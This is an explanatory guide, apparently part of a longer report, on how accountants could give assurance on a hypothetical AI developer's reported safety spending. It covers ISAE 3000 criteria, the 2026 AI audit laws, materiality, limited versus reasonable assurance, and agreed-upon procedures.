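Each team marks 20% of the projects as safety. If they chose at random, both would mark a given project as safety 20% × 20% = 4% of the time, and both would leave it out 80% × 80% = 64% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. The teams agreed on 85% of the projects, which is 17 percentage points better than chance, out of a possible 32. Dividing 17 by 32 gives a kappa of 0.53, which means the teams achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance.

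Northmere can use the 30 disputed projects to see which rules to fix. Suppose 14 are evaluations that product teams also used, eight are security projects for office systems, and eight are research on making models robust in unfamiliar situations. Northmere adds a rule that an evaluation counts toward the figure only if its results go to the release committee. Three of the 14 evaluations meet this condition, and the other 11 are excluded. Northmere also states that ordinary company security counts, which adds all eight security projects. The teams now agree on those 22 projects but still disagree about the robustness research.

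They share 36 of their 40 safety projects and agree on 192 of the 200, or 96%. Chance agreement is still 68%, so kappa is (96 − 68) ÷ 32, or 0.875. With 200 projects, a simple approximation gives 95% ranges of about 0.38 to 0.69 for the first kappa and 0.79 to 0.96 for the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

However, Northmere wrote the new rules to settle disputes about these particular projects, and the teams have already seen them. It should repeat the test on 200 new projects, preferably with new teams, before relying on the 0.875. A much lower score on the new projects would mean the redrafting had mostly settled the disputed examples instead of clarifying the definition.

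No assurance standard sets a minimum kappa, and a universal threshold would be hard to justify because kappa depends on how common safety projects are. If each team had marked 100 of the 200 projects as safety, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70 instead of 0.53.

Kappa also gives every project equal weight. Suppose the teams still disagree about eight robustness projects, of which seven cost $1 million each and one costs $20 million. The disagreement over the $20 million project alone could change Northmere's safety figure by 11%. Each team should therefore also calculate the total in dollars from the ledger, and Northmere should investigate any large gap between the totals, even if kappa is high. It should run a similar test on the preference comparisons, since two people applying clause 5 to the same sample should find that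 about the same share concerns harm.

The pilot can give the practitioner good evidence of reliability, but a high score doesn't make the definition neutral. Even the course-attendance rule could score a perfect 1, so someone still has to judge whether the activities on the list belong there.

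## Who can issue criteria that auditors may presume suitable

If a legislature or a recognised expert body defined AI safety spending, ISAE 3000 would normally allow a practitioner to presume that the definition was suitable. Northmere wrote its own basis of preparation, however, so a practitioner has to test that document against all five qualities of suitable criteria before accepting the work.

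### The six sources of criteria

Paragraph A48 of ISAE 3000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, lists six ways criteria come about. Under paragraph A49, auditors may presume that criteria produced in two of these ways are suitable. The examples in this table are hypothetical, except for Silva's rule and Northmere's document.

| Source of criteria | Example for safety spending | Presumed suitable? |
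|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | A statute that lists the activities developers must count | Yes |
| A recognised expert body with a transparent process | A definition that a professional body issues after public comment | Yes, if relevant to what users need |
| A group without a transparent process | A definition that several developers agree on in private | No |
| Scholarly journals or books | A rule from a research paper, such as Silva's for classifying papers | No |
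| A product for sale | A ratings firm's own scoring method | No |
| Criteria designed for one engagement | Northmere's basis of preparation | No |

The standard uses the term *established criteria* for criteria that come from law or a recognised expert body. The practitioner looks for signs that these are unsuitable, but has to show that the criteria in Northmere's document are suitable, using evidence such as the pilot results and comments from investors or safety researchers.

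The presumption covers only the criteria themselves. Northmere could still misapply a statutory definition, for instance by counting $45 million of reliability engineering that the statute excluded, so the practitioner would have to check the ledger just as carefully.

The presumption also holds only "in the absence of indications to the contrary". If a statute required developers to publish "the amount spent on making AI safe" and added nothing else, the requirement would be as vague as Northmere's original one-sentence claim. That vagueness would strongly indicate that the criteria were unsuitable, even though they were in law.

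Paragraphs A48 and A49 don't specify who has to recognise an expert body. A practitioner could easily defend treating the AICPA as one. Even if a new group of safety researchers and developers published its drafts and answered every comment, a practitioner would still have to decide whether anyone outside the group accepted its authority. If nobody did, the group's definition could still pass the ordinary test for suitability, but the practitioner couldn't presume that it did.

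Specific users can also agree on different criteria when established ones exist. A foundation that funded Northmere could insist on a definition of safety spending that excludes all post-training, even if a law's definition included some. The assurance report would then have to warn readers that the figure follows special purpose criteria and may not suit other purposes.

### Speed, neutrality and comparability

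A company's own rules are the quickest to produce. Northmere could write its one-page document in a few weeks. Any process with public comment takes months, and the American charity rules on joint costs, an extreme case, took more than thirty years to develop from the first guidance.

Comparability and neutrality don't always go together. Suppose five developers with ledgers like Northmere's privately agreed to count all their post-training as safety. Each would report 30%, and readers could compare the figures, but all five would rest on the same generous definition. If Northmere instead wrote a strict and fair definition that no other developer used, its figure would be neutral but useless for ranking companies.

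A legislature has no direct interest in a high figure, although developers can lobby it. Its definition makes figures comparable only where the law applies. If one state counted research, evaluations, misuse monitoring and security, and another left out security, Northmere could truthfully report 15% in the first state and 9% in the second. An international body could avoid this, but it would probably take longer to agree on a definition.

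Academic definitions come from people with less at stake in a company's figure, but peer reviewers don't normally check whether an accountant could apply a paper's definition to a ledger. Silva's comparison also showed how far two such definitions can differ.

### The AICPA's stablecoin criteria

The AICPA recently supplied missing criteria for stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to assets such as US dollars. Holders want to know whether the issuer has enough money to redeem every token. Diana Krupica, a senior manager at the AICPA, said it wrote the criteria because holders could not easily tell how much cash an issuer had in the bank or whether that cash was available to them, according to Accounting Today.

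Whether an issuer has enough cash to back its tokens depends on which tokens and which cash it counts. Suppose it has created 100 million one-dollar tokens and holds 10 million of them itself. It has $95 million in the bank, including $8 million pledged to a lender. If it excludes its own tokens and counts all the cash, it has $5 million more than it needs. If it counts every token and all the cash, it is $5 million short. If it excludes both its own tokens and the pledged cash, it is $3 million short.

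AICPA's *2025 Criteria for Stablecoin Reporting* (2025) covers the number of redeemable tokens outstanding, the assets available to redeem them, and whether those assets at least equal the tokens. It also includes a model presentation for each, so issuers share a layout as well as definitions. A body defining safety spending could similarly publish a model table with fixed lines and a fixed denominator.

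*AICPA Issues Guidance for Reporting on Stablecoins* (O'Bannon, 2025) reported that the AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee issued the criteria in March 2025 after asking for public comment. Criteria developed through this kind of process can qualify for the presumption of suitability. The AICPA called the March criteria the first available framework for stablecoin issuers and planned to release draft criteria for issuers' controls the following month. It added the final controls criteria on 12 January 2026.

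According to the Journal of Accountancy, the first part covers tokens and assets at a specific point in time, while the second gives control objectives for the issuer's operations. The controls matter because an issuer could have enough cash on the reporting date and too little a week later. For safety spending, a second part might cover the controls over compute logs and project codes.

The process was open, but the people involved had an interest in the outcome. The chair of the group that drafted the control criteria was a partner in PwC's digital assurance practice, and accounting firms can earn fees from examining issuers against such criteria. This isn't evidence of bias, since drafting the criteria requires people who understand both assurance and digital assets, but it does mean that keeping the criteria neutral depends partly on public comment.

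Issuers use the criteria to prepare their reports, and accountants examine those reports against the same criteria. AICPA (2026) credits the first part with eliminating inconsistencies in reporting. This is the publisher's own assessment, and it can hold only for issuers that follow the criteria. No count of those issuers is known.

The criteria also have what appears to be a loose connection to the GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law of 2025. According to its listing, the Journal of Accountancy podcast *Why stablecoin controls create a solid foundation in an evolving environment* (2026) explains how the guidance aligns with the Act. Alignment alone doesn't make them criteria set by law. A regulator would have to write them into a rule, and no rule under the Act is known to include them. Until one does, their claim to be established criteria depends on the AICPA's standing and its process.

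Safety spending would be harder to define because people disagree about whether activities such as security and post-training are safety work. Stablecoin issuers may dispute details, but everyone agrees that the underlying question is whether holders can get their money back. Accountants could write the rules on periods, shared costs and disclosure for safety spending, but they would need AI researchers, and probably critics of the developers, to settle which activities count.

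### What the 2026 AI rules require

As of early December 2026, no known AI law or standard defines safety spending, but several new measures deal with audits of AI developers, and one could indirectly lead an auditor to examine a spending claim. The table covers the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and two California laws signed on 9 September, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026). It also includes New York's RAISE Act and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

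| Measure | What it requires | Benchmark | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and a yearly independent audit, from 2028 | The Act's own requirements and the developer's framework | Not mentioned |
| California SB 813 | A state process for designating expert verifiers, by 2028 | Criteria for choosing verifiers | Not mentioned |
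| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors, from 2029 | Widely recognised industry standards, where appropriate ones exist | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plans, updated yearly | The developer's own plan, with no independent audit | No known requirement |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | None known | No known requirement |

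Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with section 10 of the Act, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

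Section 10 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer tests for catastrophic risks and protects unreleased model weights. None concerns the money, staff numbers or compute devoted to safety. The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but auditing standards govern how an auditor gathers evidence and reports, and don't define what the auditor measures.

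Much of the benchmark therefore comes from the developer. The law firm Akerman describes the audit as a check on whether developers follow their stated protocols. If Northmere's framework promised to spend at least $20 million a year on dangerous-capability evaluations, the Act would require it to keep that promise, and the auditor would have to examine the spending. But Northmere would still define what counts as an evaluation, and the legal duty to keep the promise would not make that definition established criteria. A developer could also avoid the question by making no promises about spending.

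Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An inflated safety budget might violate this prohibition if the developer presented it as evidence of good risk management. Since the audit covers compliance with the whole section, an auditor might then have to consider the figure. But the prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and because safety spending has no agreed definition, a developer could defend a wide range of figures as reasonable.

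The criteria in California's SB 813 concern who may become an "independent verification organization", such as whether an applicant has enough technical expertise. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods for assessing AI systems, and no developer has to hire a verification organization. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the bill as a voluntary, flexible framework.

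According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards, procedures and criteria for assessing AI systems. Those could have become established criteria for judging a system's safety, though not for measuring what a company spent on safety. The enacted law has no such commission, but it requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A similar group could help if California ever wanted to define safety spending.

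AB 1405 regulates auditors, and from 2029 it requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, so an assurance report on a spending figure that Northmere published voluntarily would probably fall outside it. Licensed accountants can meet the law's reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards, including the AICPA's attestation standards, but those who do so would still need suitable criteria.

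**New York and Washington.** Illinois is the only one of the three states whose frontier AI law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The White House accord, reported in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), goes further than New York's law by calling for an outside auditor, but it isn't legally enforceable. A signatory could keep a promise to have an auditor even if that auditor never examined its safety budget.

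More audit rules may follow. DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire licensed verifiers, and that Virginia had ordered a study of a similar system. Neither is known to define safety spending.

### Whether to write an official definition now

An official definition would make companies' figures comparable. Suppose a competitor has the same ledger as Northmere but counts all its post-training as safety spending. It reports 30% while Northmere reports 18%, and an investor who compares the two would favor the company with the looser definition. Under a shared definition, both would report the same share. Northmere also could no longer take a weak definition to another accounting firm after the first had rejected it.

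Issuing even a provisional definition now would also help developers know which records to keep from the start. If a final definition were issued in 2030, they could then use those records to apply it to several earlier years.

The history of RLHF is a good reason to be cautious about lists of safety techniques. RLHF began as a safety technique, so a sensible list written in its early days might have included "training models with human feedback". Northmere could now use that list to count all its post-training as safety spending. The list would also omit new kinds of safety research.

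The presumption of suitability could make an outdated definition harder to challenge. If the definition came from Northmere, a practitioner would have to ask whether it was biased. If the same definition were in a statute, the practitioner could start by presuming it was unbiased, and Northmere could answer critics by saying that it had followed the law.

An official list would also influence how companies spend money. Suppose Northmere spends $10 million on research into discrimination, which the list excludes, and moves that money to evaluations, which it includes. Its reported safety spending rises from $180 million to $190 million. Northmere has funded new evaluations rather than relabelled existing work, but whether the public is safer depends on the value of the research it stopped. Governments often steer spending deliberately, but here they would be doing it without good evidence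 about which safety work is most useful.

Businesses have made a related objection to AI audits in general. At a July 2025 hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature without objective standards, while a supporter compared AI audits to financial audits. The exact wording is uncertain because the source, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), is an AI-written summary. The objection has some force, but the comparison with financial audits supports writing standards sooner, since accounting rules exist largely because people wrote them.

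These arguments apply differently to a definition used for disclosure and one used to set a spending requirement. If a professional body defined separate lines for research, evaluations, security, monitoring and post-training, developers could publish comparable amounts without anyone deciding which lines count as safety. A reader who thought post-training didn't count could exclude it for every company. Mistakes in the list would be a nuisance until the next revision. But if a law required a third of research spending to go to safety, a mistake in its definition of safety could misdirect hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

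A body such as the AICPA could reasonably start on the disclosure lines now, with AI researchers involved and a fixed date for revising them. It could test a draft on several developers' ledgers before issuing it, as Northmere did with its own. A legislature would do better to wait for those results before setting a minimum percentage, because no leading developer has published a safety budget that would show what a given percentage means.

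## Choosing and carrying out limited or reasonable assurance

The test for suitable criteria is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. Once Northmere's basis of preparation passes it, Northmere and the practitioner must agree on which level the engagement will provide. Their choice determines how much evidence the practitioner gathers and how likely a serious error is to go unnoticed.

### The risk that each level accepts

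The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISAE 3000 distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance by *engagement risk*, the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the figure is materially misstated. For example, if Northmere had overstated its safety spending by $12 million, the practitioner might miss the error and issue a clean report. The practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level for reasonable assurance and accepts a higher risk for limited assurance, though the limited work must still be likely to raise users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

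A clean report is usually wrong only if Northmere makes a material error, its controls miss it, and the practitioner's work misses it too. The practitioner directly influences only the last. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance of a material error and a 40% chance that Northmere's controls miss it. If the practitioner's tests would miss 10% of the remaining errors, the overall risk of a wrong clean report is 50% × 40% × 10%, or 2%. If lighter work would miss half of them, the risk is 10%. In practice, ISAE 3000 treats engagement risk as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement.

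Limited assurance ranges from just above a trivial amount of confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two practitioners could therefore do very different amounts of work and both call the result limited assurance.

### How the work differs

Paragraphs 46 to 49 of ISAE 3000 set out the main differences:

| Stage | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for possible errors | Identify areas where a material misstatement is likely | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement |
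| Learning how the company produced the figure | Consider the process | Evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls and check that the company has put them in place |
| Gathering evidence | Address the likely problem areas | Respond to the assessed risks, and test whether controls work in two situations |
| Dealing with surprises | Do extra work if the figure may be materially misstated | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned work |

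For limited assurance, the practitioner might identify post-training as a likely problem area because Northmere estimates that line from a sample. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also consider how the estimate could go wrong and how serious each error would be. Northmere might have misread the raters' instructions, drawn the sample from an unusual month, or multiplied the share by the wrong total, and each error requires a different test.

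The work on controls differs in a similar way. Suppose a Northmere accountant must approve every new project code. For limited assurance, the practitioner could ask how staff assign the codes. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must do more than ask, judging whether the approval step could catch a wrong code and confirming that the step exists, perhaps by inspecting the record of one approval.

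One approval record doesn't show that the step worked all year. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must test whether it did if they plan to rely on the control, for instance by checking fewer projects because the accountant has already reviewed them all. The practitioner must also test controls when other procedures can't provide enough evidence, which could easily happen with compute logs. If software assigns millions of jobs to projects automatically, checking a few hundred won't show whether an engineer could have changed the rest. The practitioner would need to test who can edit the log and whether the system records their edits.

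If a practitioner providing limited assurance sees signs of a material misstatement, paragraph 49 of ISAE 3000 requires them to investigate, even if the planned work is finished. They must continue until they can conclude either that a material misstatement is unlikely or that there is one. A small error may need no follow-up, and the standard gives the example of a possible error of 100 units when materiality is 10,000. But if the criteria allow a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%, more work may be necessary. If the practitioner can't settle the matter, they must qualify their conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

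At both levels of assurance, the practitioner has to ask whether Northmere knows of any intentional misstatement, keep track of uncorrected errors that aren't clearly trivial, and request written confirmation that Northmere has provided all the relevant information. That confirmation can't replace other evidence the practitioner could reasonably expect to obtain.

### American terms and the wording of the conclusions

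Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* describes the approach in a review, the American form of limited assurance, as "risk awareness", in contrast to the risk assessment in an examination. The article also says that asking questions alone is not enough for a review. A reviewer normally also uses *analytical procedures*, which compare figures with what the reviewer would expect from other information.

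Under the AICPA's 2026 proposals, a practitioner conducting an examination would have to obtain evidence that information such as a compute log was accurate and complete. A review would not include that requirement.

Applied to Northmere, the conclusions could read:

| Level | International wording | American wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, Northmere prepared its AI safety spending figure, in all material respects, in accordance with its Basis of Preparation." | "In our opinion, Northmere's assertion that its figure follows its Basis of Preparation is fairly stated, in all material respects." |
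| Limited assurance | "On the basis of our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Northmere did not prepare its figure, in all material respects, in accordance with its Basis of Preparation." | "On the basis of our review, we are not aware of any material modifications that Northmere should make to its figure for it to follow its Basis of Preparation." |

An American examiner can give an opinion on either the figure or the company's assertion about it, according to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. CFA Institute reproduces a real opinion on a company's assertion about its environmental, social and governance metrics. Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020) explains that the phrase "material modifications" comes from the American review standard. That standard requires the reviewer to disclose the procedures performed and allows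 an adverse conclusion if the figure is materially and pervasively wrong, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

### How large an error matters

A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions. ISAE 3000 doesn't set a percentage. If the practitioner uses a conventional 5% of the reported figure, the threshold for Northmere's $180 million is $9 million.

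The materiality threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because it depends on what users need to know. Limited assurance carries a greater risk of missing errors above that threshold.

Northmere, for example, counted 20% of its $150 million post-training cost, or $30 million, as safety spending. If only 12% of the comparisons were harm-related, the correct amount would be $18 million, and total safety spending would be $168 million. The $12 million error is above the $9 million threshold, so Northmere would have to correct its figure to get a clean report. Its safety share would fall from 18% to 16.8%.

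With the stand-alone cost method of allocation, Northmere would have counted $37.5 million, or $7.5 million more, raising its total from $180 million to $187.5 million. Counting only traceable costs would have given $162 million. If its basis of preparation allowed "any reasonable method", the practitioner couldn't call any of these totals a misstatement, although the highest is $25.5 million above the lowest, a gap nearly three times the materiality threshold.

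The assurance report could disclose which method Northmere used, but readers still couldn't compare Northmere's figure with that of a company using another method. The criteria therefore have to specify the method, as clause 5 of Northmere's document does by requiring a count of comparisons. Under that clause, using the stand-alone method would misstate the figure by $7.5 million.

That amount is below the $9 million threshold, but it could be material when combined with other errors. If Northmere had also overstated its security costs by $2 million, the total error would be $9.5 million. Practitioners may therefore plan their tests around a smaller amount, such as $6 million, to leave room for several small errors and for errors they don't find. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the American proposals for sustainability information would require practitioners to set such an amount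 for numerical disclosures in both examinations and reviews.

A small error can still matter. Suppose Northmere had promised to spend at least 17.5% of its research budget on safety. An overstatement of $6 million would be below the threshold, but correcting it would reduce the share to 17.4% and show that Northmere had broken its promise. An investor or regulator could reasonably care about that. The practitioner would also consider whether the error was deliberate.

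The threshold also depends on which line readers use. A $5 million error is less than 3% of the $180 million total but 10% of the $50 million for research and evaluations. If the engagement covered only that line, a 5% threshold would be $2.5 million. Even when the engagement covers the total, the practitioner may need a lower threshold for this line because Northmere publishes it separately and some readers will look only at research.

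Some errors have no dollar amount. Northmere might give the correct $100 million for security and monitoring but fail to disclose that the figure includes ordinary company security, so many readers would misunderstand it. The AICPA has published guidance on judging materiality in such cases, although CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Discussion Paper Prepares CPAs Making Professional Judgments on Attestation Materiality* (2020) describes it as nonauthoritative, meaning practitioners don't have to follow it.

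### Limited assurance on the $180 million

The practitioner might start by interviewing the accountants who prepare the figure, the managers who approve safety projects, and the engineers who maintain the compute logs. They could then compare spending across the year. Suppose Northmere recorded the following amounts for security and misuse monitoring:

| Quarter | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
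| First | 22 |
| Second | 22 |
| Third | 22 |
| Fourth | 34 |
| Total | 100 |

Staff numbers and customer use grew only slightly, so the practitioner expected spending of about $23 million in the fourth quarter. Reported spending was $11 million higher. That difference exceeds the materiality threshold, so the practitioner needs an explanation. Northmere's head of security attributes the difference to outside contractors who tested the company's defences.

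A plausible answer is sometimes enough, but here the practitioner would probably also want the contract and invoices, because a company short of a target would have reason to move costs into safety late in the year. If the invoices supported $9 million, the remaining $2 million would be below the threshold, and the practitioner would add it to the list of possible errors. If the invoices showed that the contractors had spent their time preventing outages, the $9 million would count as reliability engineering, which Northmere's rules exclude. The practitioner would then have found a material misstatement in a limited assurance engagement, or at least one large enough to need correction when combined with other errors.

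Trend analysis might not reveal the problem with post-training. Suppose Northmere drew its whole sample of 2,000 comparisons from a month when raters were working on weapons questions. It classified every comparison correctly, and 400, or 20%, concerned harm. But over the full year, the share was only 12%. The quarterly figures would show nothing unusual because Northmere applied the same 20% to each quarter.

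A practitioner providing limited assurance might reread 50 of the 2,000 comparisons, agree with all the labels, and hear from Northmere that the sample was random. They would have no obvious reason to suspect a $12 million error. The dates of the sampled comparisons would have exposed the error, and a careful practitioner might ask for them at either level of assurance.

### Reasonable assurance on the same figure

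For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also question staff and study trends, but with more precise expectations and probably monthly data. They would then test the records behind each line.

To check the research and evaluations line, the practitioner could select the largest projects and a random sample of the others. Suppose one evaluation project has a reported cost of $4 million, made up of $1.5 million in pay and one million chip-hours at $2.50 each. Payroll records and timesheets support the pay figure, but according to the compute log, 400,000 of the chip-hours went to an ordinary product test, so Northmere has overstated the project's cost by $1 million.

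Errors in a sample also suggest errors elsewhere. If the practitioner tested $20 million of the $50 million line and found a net overstatement of $1.2 million, the error rate would be 6%. At that rate, the whole line would be overstated by $3 million. This estimate works only if the tested projects are typical of the rest, so the practitioner should treat the largest projects separately.

A practitioner who selects projects only from Northmere's safety list could find costs that don't belong there, but not safety projects that Northmere had left out. To find those, the practitioner has to start from the full research ledger and check whether any projects in "everything else" meet the definition.

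Under ISAE 3000, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the company, is documented, or the practitioner obtains it directly. A supplier's bill is therefore better evidence of what chips cost than an engineer's recollection. A timesheet that a researcher filled in each week is better than one filled in for the whole year in December. A compute log is more reliable if the controls over it work.

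The practitioner would also reread the approval documents that clause 3 requires, check each date against the first compute job, and compare the safety question with what the team did. For evaluations, they would also read the release committee's minutes.

For post-training, the practitioner would draw a new sample from the full year. If 48 of 400 comparisons concerned harm, the estimate would be 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence against Northmere's 20%, but it doesn't establish whether the error is material, because the range implies an overstatement of $7.2 million to $16.8 million and the lower end is below the $9 million threshold.

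A larger sample would settle whether the overstatement exceeds the threshold. If the practitioner examined 2,000 comparisons and 240 concerned harm, the margin would be about 1.4 percentage points and the overstatement would be between about $9.9 million and $14.1 million, a range entirely above the threshold. Reasonable assurance would add this evidence, which the earlier check of 50 comparisons could not provide because it only confirmed the labels in a badly chosen sample.

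### Using an AI expert

An accountant may not be able to tell whether an interpretability project addressed its stated safety question or simply made a model faster. An independent AI expert can help. Under paragraph 52, the practitioner must:

- evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity;
- understand enough of the field to judge the work;
- agree with the expert on its nature, scope and objectives; and
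- evaluate whether the completed work is adequate.

These requirements apply at both levels, but an expert will probably do more for reasonable assurance. The expert might read project plans, code and results for 40 difficult projects and report whether each meets clause 3 of the basis of preparation. The practitioner should make clear that the expert's job is to apply that clause. Otherwise, one expert might reject all interpretability work because they consider it useless, and another might accept reliability engineering, though neither view shows whether Northmere followed its rules.

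An objective expert could be hard to find, because many people with the right knowledge may have worked for Northmere or a competitor, own shares in one of them, or receive research grants from Northmere. The practitioner has to ask about such interests if the expert comes from outside the practitioner's firm. An expert who played a large part in preparing the figure would be a particularly bad choice, since they would be checking their own work.

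The practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion, so they can't adopt the expert's answers without checking whether the expert saw complete records, used sensible assumptions and treated similar projects alike. If the expert classified two nearly identical evaluations differently, the practitioner could ask for more work or do further tests.

### What speaks for each level

Limited assurance is much more common than reasonable assurance for sustainability information, the closest large body of practice. Press Portal's *More Global Companies Seek Assurance on Sustainability Reporting* (2025) reports that 73% of large companies in G20 countries obtained assurance on some of their sustainability disclosures in 2023, up from 51% in 2019. Most of it was limited. In WBCSD (2025), a business association's review of sustainability reports, 83% of the reports had limited assurance, 16%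 had a mix of the two, and 1% had reasonable assurance. Companies named cost, time and data collection as obstacles to reasonable assurance.

Little good evidence exists on how much more reasonable assurance costs than limited assurance. Socious, in a marketing post that gives no source, puts the annual cost at €50,000 to €150,000 for limited assurance and €100,000 to €300,000 for reasonable assurance. These amounts are for companies' sustainability disclosures under EU law, so they don't translate directly to the cost of assuring a single spending figure. Socious also expects reasonable assurance to become mandatory in the EU, but according to Ciferi, an online guide, a 2026 directive dropped that plan.

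The Journal of Accountancy reported an older estimate from a partner at one of the four largest accounting firms, who put the fee for sustainability assurance at 5% to 10% of a company's audit fee. If Northmere paid $5 million for its annual audit, the assurance fee would be $250,000 to $500,000. Even twice the higher amount would be less than 0.6% of the spending Northmere wants to report. The fee is therefore a weak reason for a developer of this size to choose limited assurance, although the time its engineers spend finding records could cost more.

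New reporting systems are a better reason to start with limited assurance. KPMG, which sells both services, observes that generally only companies with the most mature sustainability reporting obtain reasonable assurance. In its first year, Northmere might have reliable invoices and project records but no history of checking its controls over compute logs. It could start with limited assurance, use the year to fix weaknesses, and seek reasonable assurance the next year. But limited assurance doesn't make up for missing records, because Northmere still needs a reasonable basis for its figure and the practitioner still needs evidence for a conclusion.

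The case for reasonable assurance depends mainly on what users would lose if the figure were wrong. If Northmere is publishing the $180 million as background information, limited assurance may be enough. But if a funder will release $50 million only when Northmere spends at least 17.5% of its research budget on safety, a wrong figure could be expensive. ISAE 3000 notes that the consequences of an error can be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to users.

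Northmere could also obtain a separate conclusion on each of its three lines, with reasonable assurance on research and security and limited assurance on post-training. This would be cheaper than reasonable assurance on all three, but post-training, which depends most on estimation, would receive the least scrutiny. Reasonable assurance on two lines also wouldn't give readers reasonable assurance on the 18% total, which may be the figure they care about most.

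Evidence on errors supports having some assurance but doesn't help much with choosing the level. A study summarised in the Journal of Accountancy examined 472 restatements of sustainability information, about 25% of which corrected errors, and linked assurance to more such corrections. Assurance providers probably found some of those errors, though companies with poor records may also be more likely to seek assurance. Using data from 32 countries, Bentley‐Goode, Simnett and colleagues (2025) found in *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting* that companies were more likely to correct earlier errors when an accounting firm, rather than another type of provider, gave the assurance. Neither study shows how many errors reasonable assurance finds that limited assurance misses.

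### Changing the level during the engagement

Suppose Northmere has asked for reasonable assurance. In February, the practitioner discovers that an automatic clean-up deleted the compute logs for the first three months of the year. Those logs supported $15 million of the safety figure. Northmere then asks to change to limited assurance.

Paragraph 29 of ISAE 3000 allows a change to the terms of an engagement only with a reasonable justification. Under paragraph A59, being unable to get enough evidence for reasonable assurance doesn't justify switching to limited assurance. Otherwise, a company could respond to every gap in its records by asking for a less demanding engagement, and the practitioner would then issue a clean limited conclusion despite knowing that evidence was missing for an amount well above the $9 million threshold.

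The practitioner should first look for other evidence. Backup copies, bills from a cloud provider or the test results might show which jobs Northmere ran. If these support the $15 million, the deleted logs no longer prevent a conclusion. If they don't, the practitioner has to qualify or disclaim the conclusion, or withdraw from the engagement.

A change can be justified if users' needs change or if there was a misunderstanding about the engagement. For example, the funder that required reasonable assurance might withdraw its offer, leaving only readers for whom limited assurance is enough. Even then, the practitioner can't disregard evidence from before the change. If they had already found the $12 million post-training error, they would have to address it in the limited assurance engagement too.

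## Reporting findings when there are no suitable criteria

Suppose Northmere had the same ledger but had never written its basis of preparation. It still publishes AI safety spending of $180 million, or 18% of its research and development budget, and its finance department keeps a schedule of the projects included in the figure. A practitioner couldn't give even limited assurance on the $180 million, because nothing defines which projects belong on the schedule. They could still check whether the schedule adds up and matches the ledger, and whether each project has an approval record.

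Without suitable criteria, a practitioner would report findings through an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The international rules are in the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400. The practitioner reports only the result of each agreed step, and readers draw their own conclusions.

One of the standard's sample reports covers a company's purchasing. The practitioner obtains a list of 125 contracts, finds that 37 are worth more than $25,000, and compares those with the bidding records. For 36 of them, at least three approved contractors had bid. The remaining contract, worth $65,000, had no bidding, and the report includes management's explanation that there was an emergency. The practitioner doesn't conclude that the company followed its purchasing policy, or that the emergency justified departing from it.

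### Why the work can go ahead

Assurance requires suitable criteria for the figure, but ISRS 4400 doesn't, because its conditions apply to the procedures and their results. Paragraph 13(f) defines findings as factual results that someone else could objectively verify, and excludes opinions, conclusions and recommendations. Under paragraph 22(c), the practitioner can accept the work only if they can describe the procedures and findings objectively, in clear terms that don't mislead and aren't open to different interpretations. Under paragraph A12, different practitioners who perform the same procedures should get equivalent results.

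Each step has to produce consistent findings on its own, whichever practitioner performs it. This is similar to the reliability that ISAE 3000 requires of criteria. Two practitioners might never agree on whether a project to prevent outages is safety work, but they would still find the same date on its approval record.

A procedure such as "determine whether each project on the schedule is safety work" would bring back the original problem. One practitioner might accept the outage project and another might reject it, so the result would be an opinion. Northmere could replace this step with "inspect each approval record and report whether it names weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, self-harm or deception as a harm the project is meant to reduce". Practitioners should agree on the answers, but these describe only the records, which managers can still word to suit the figure.

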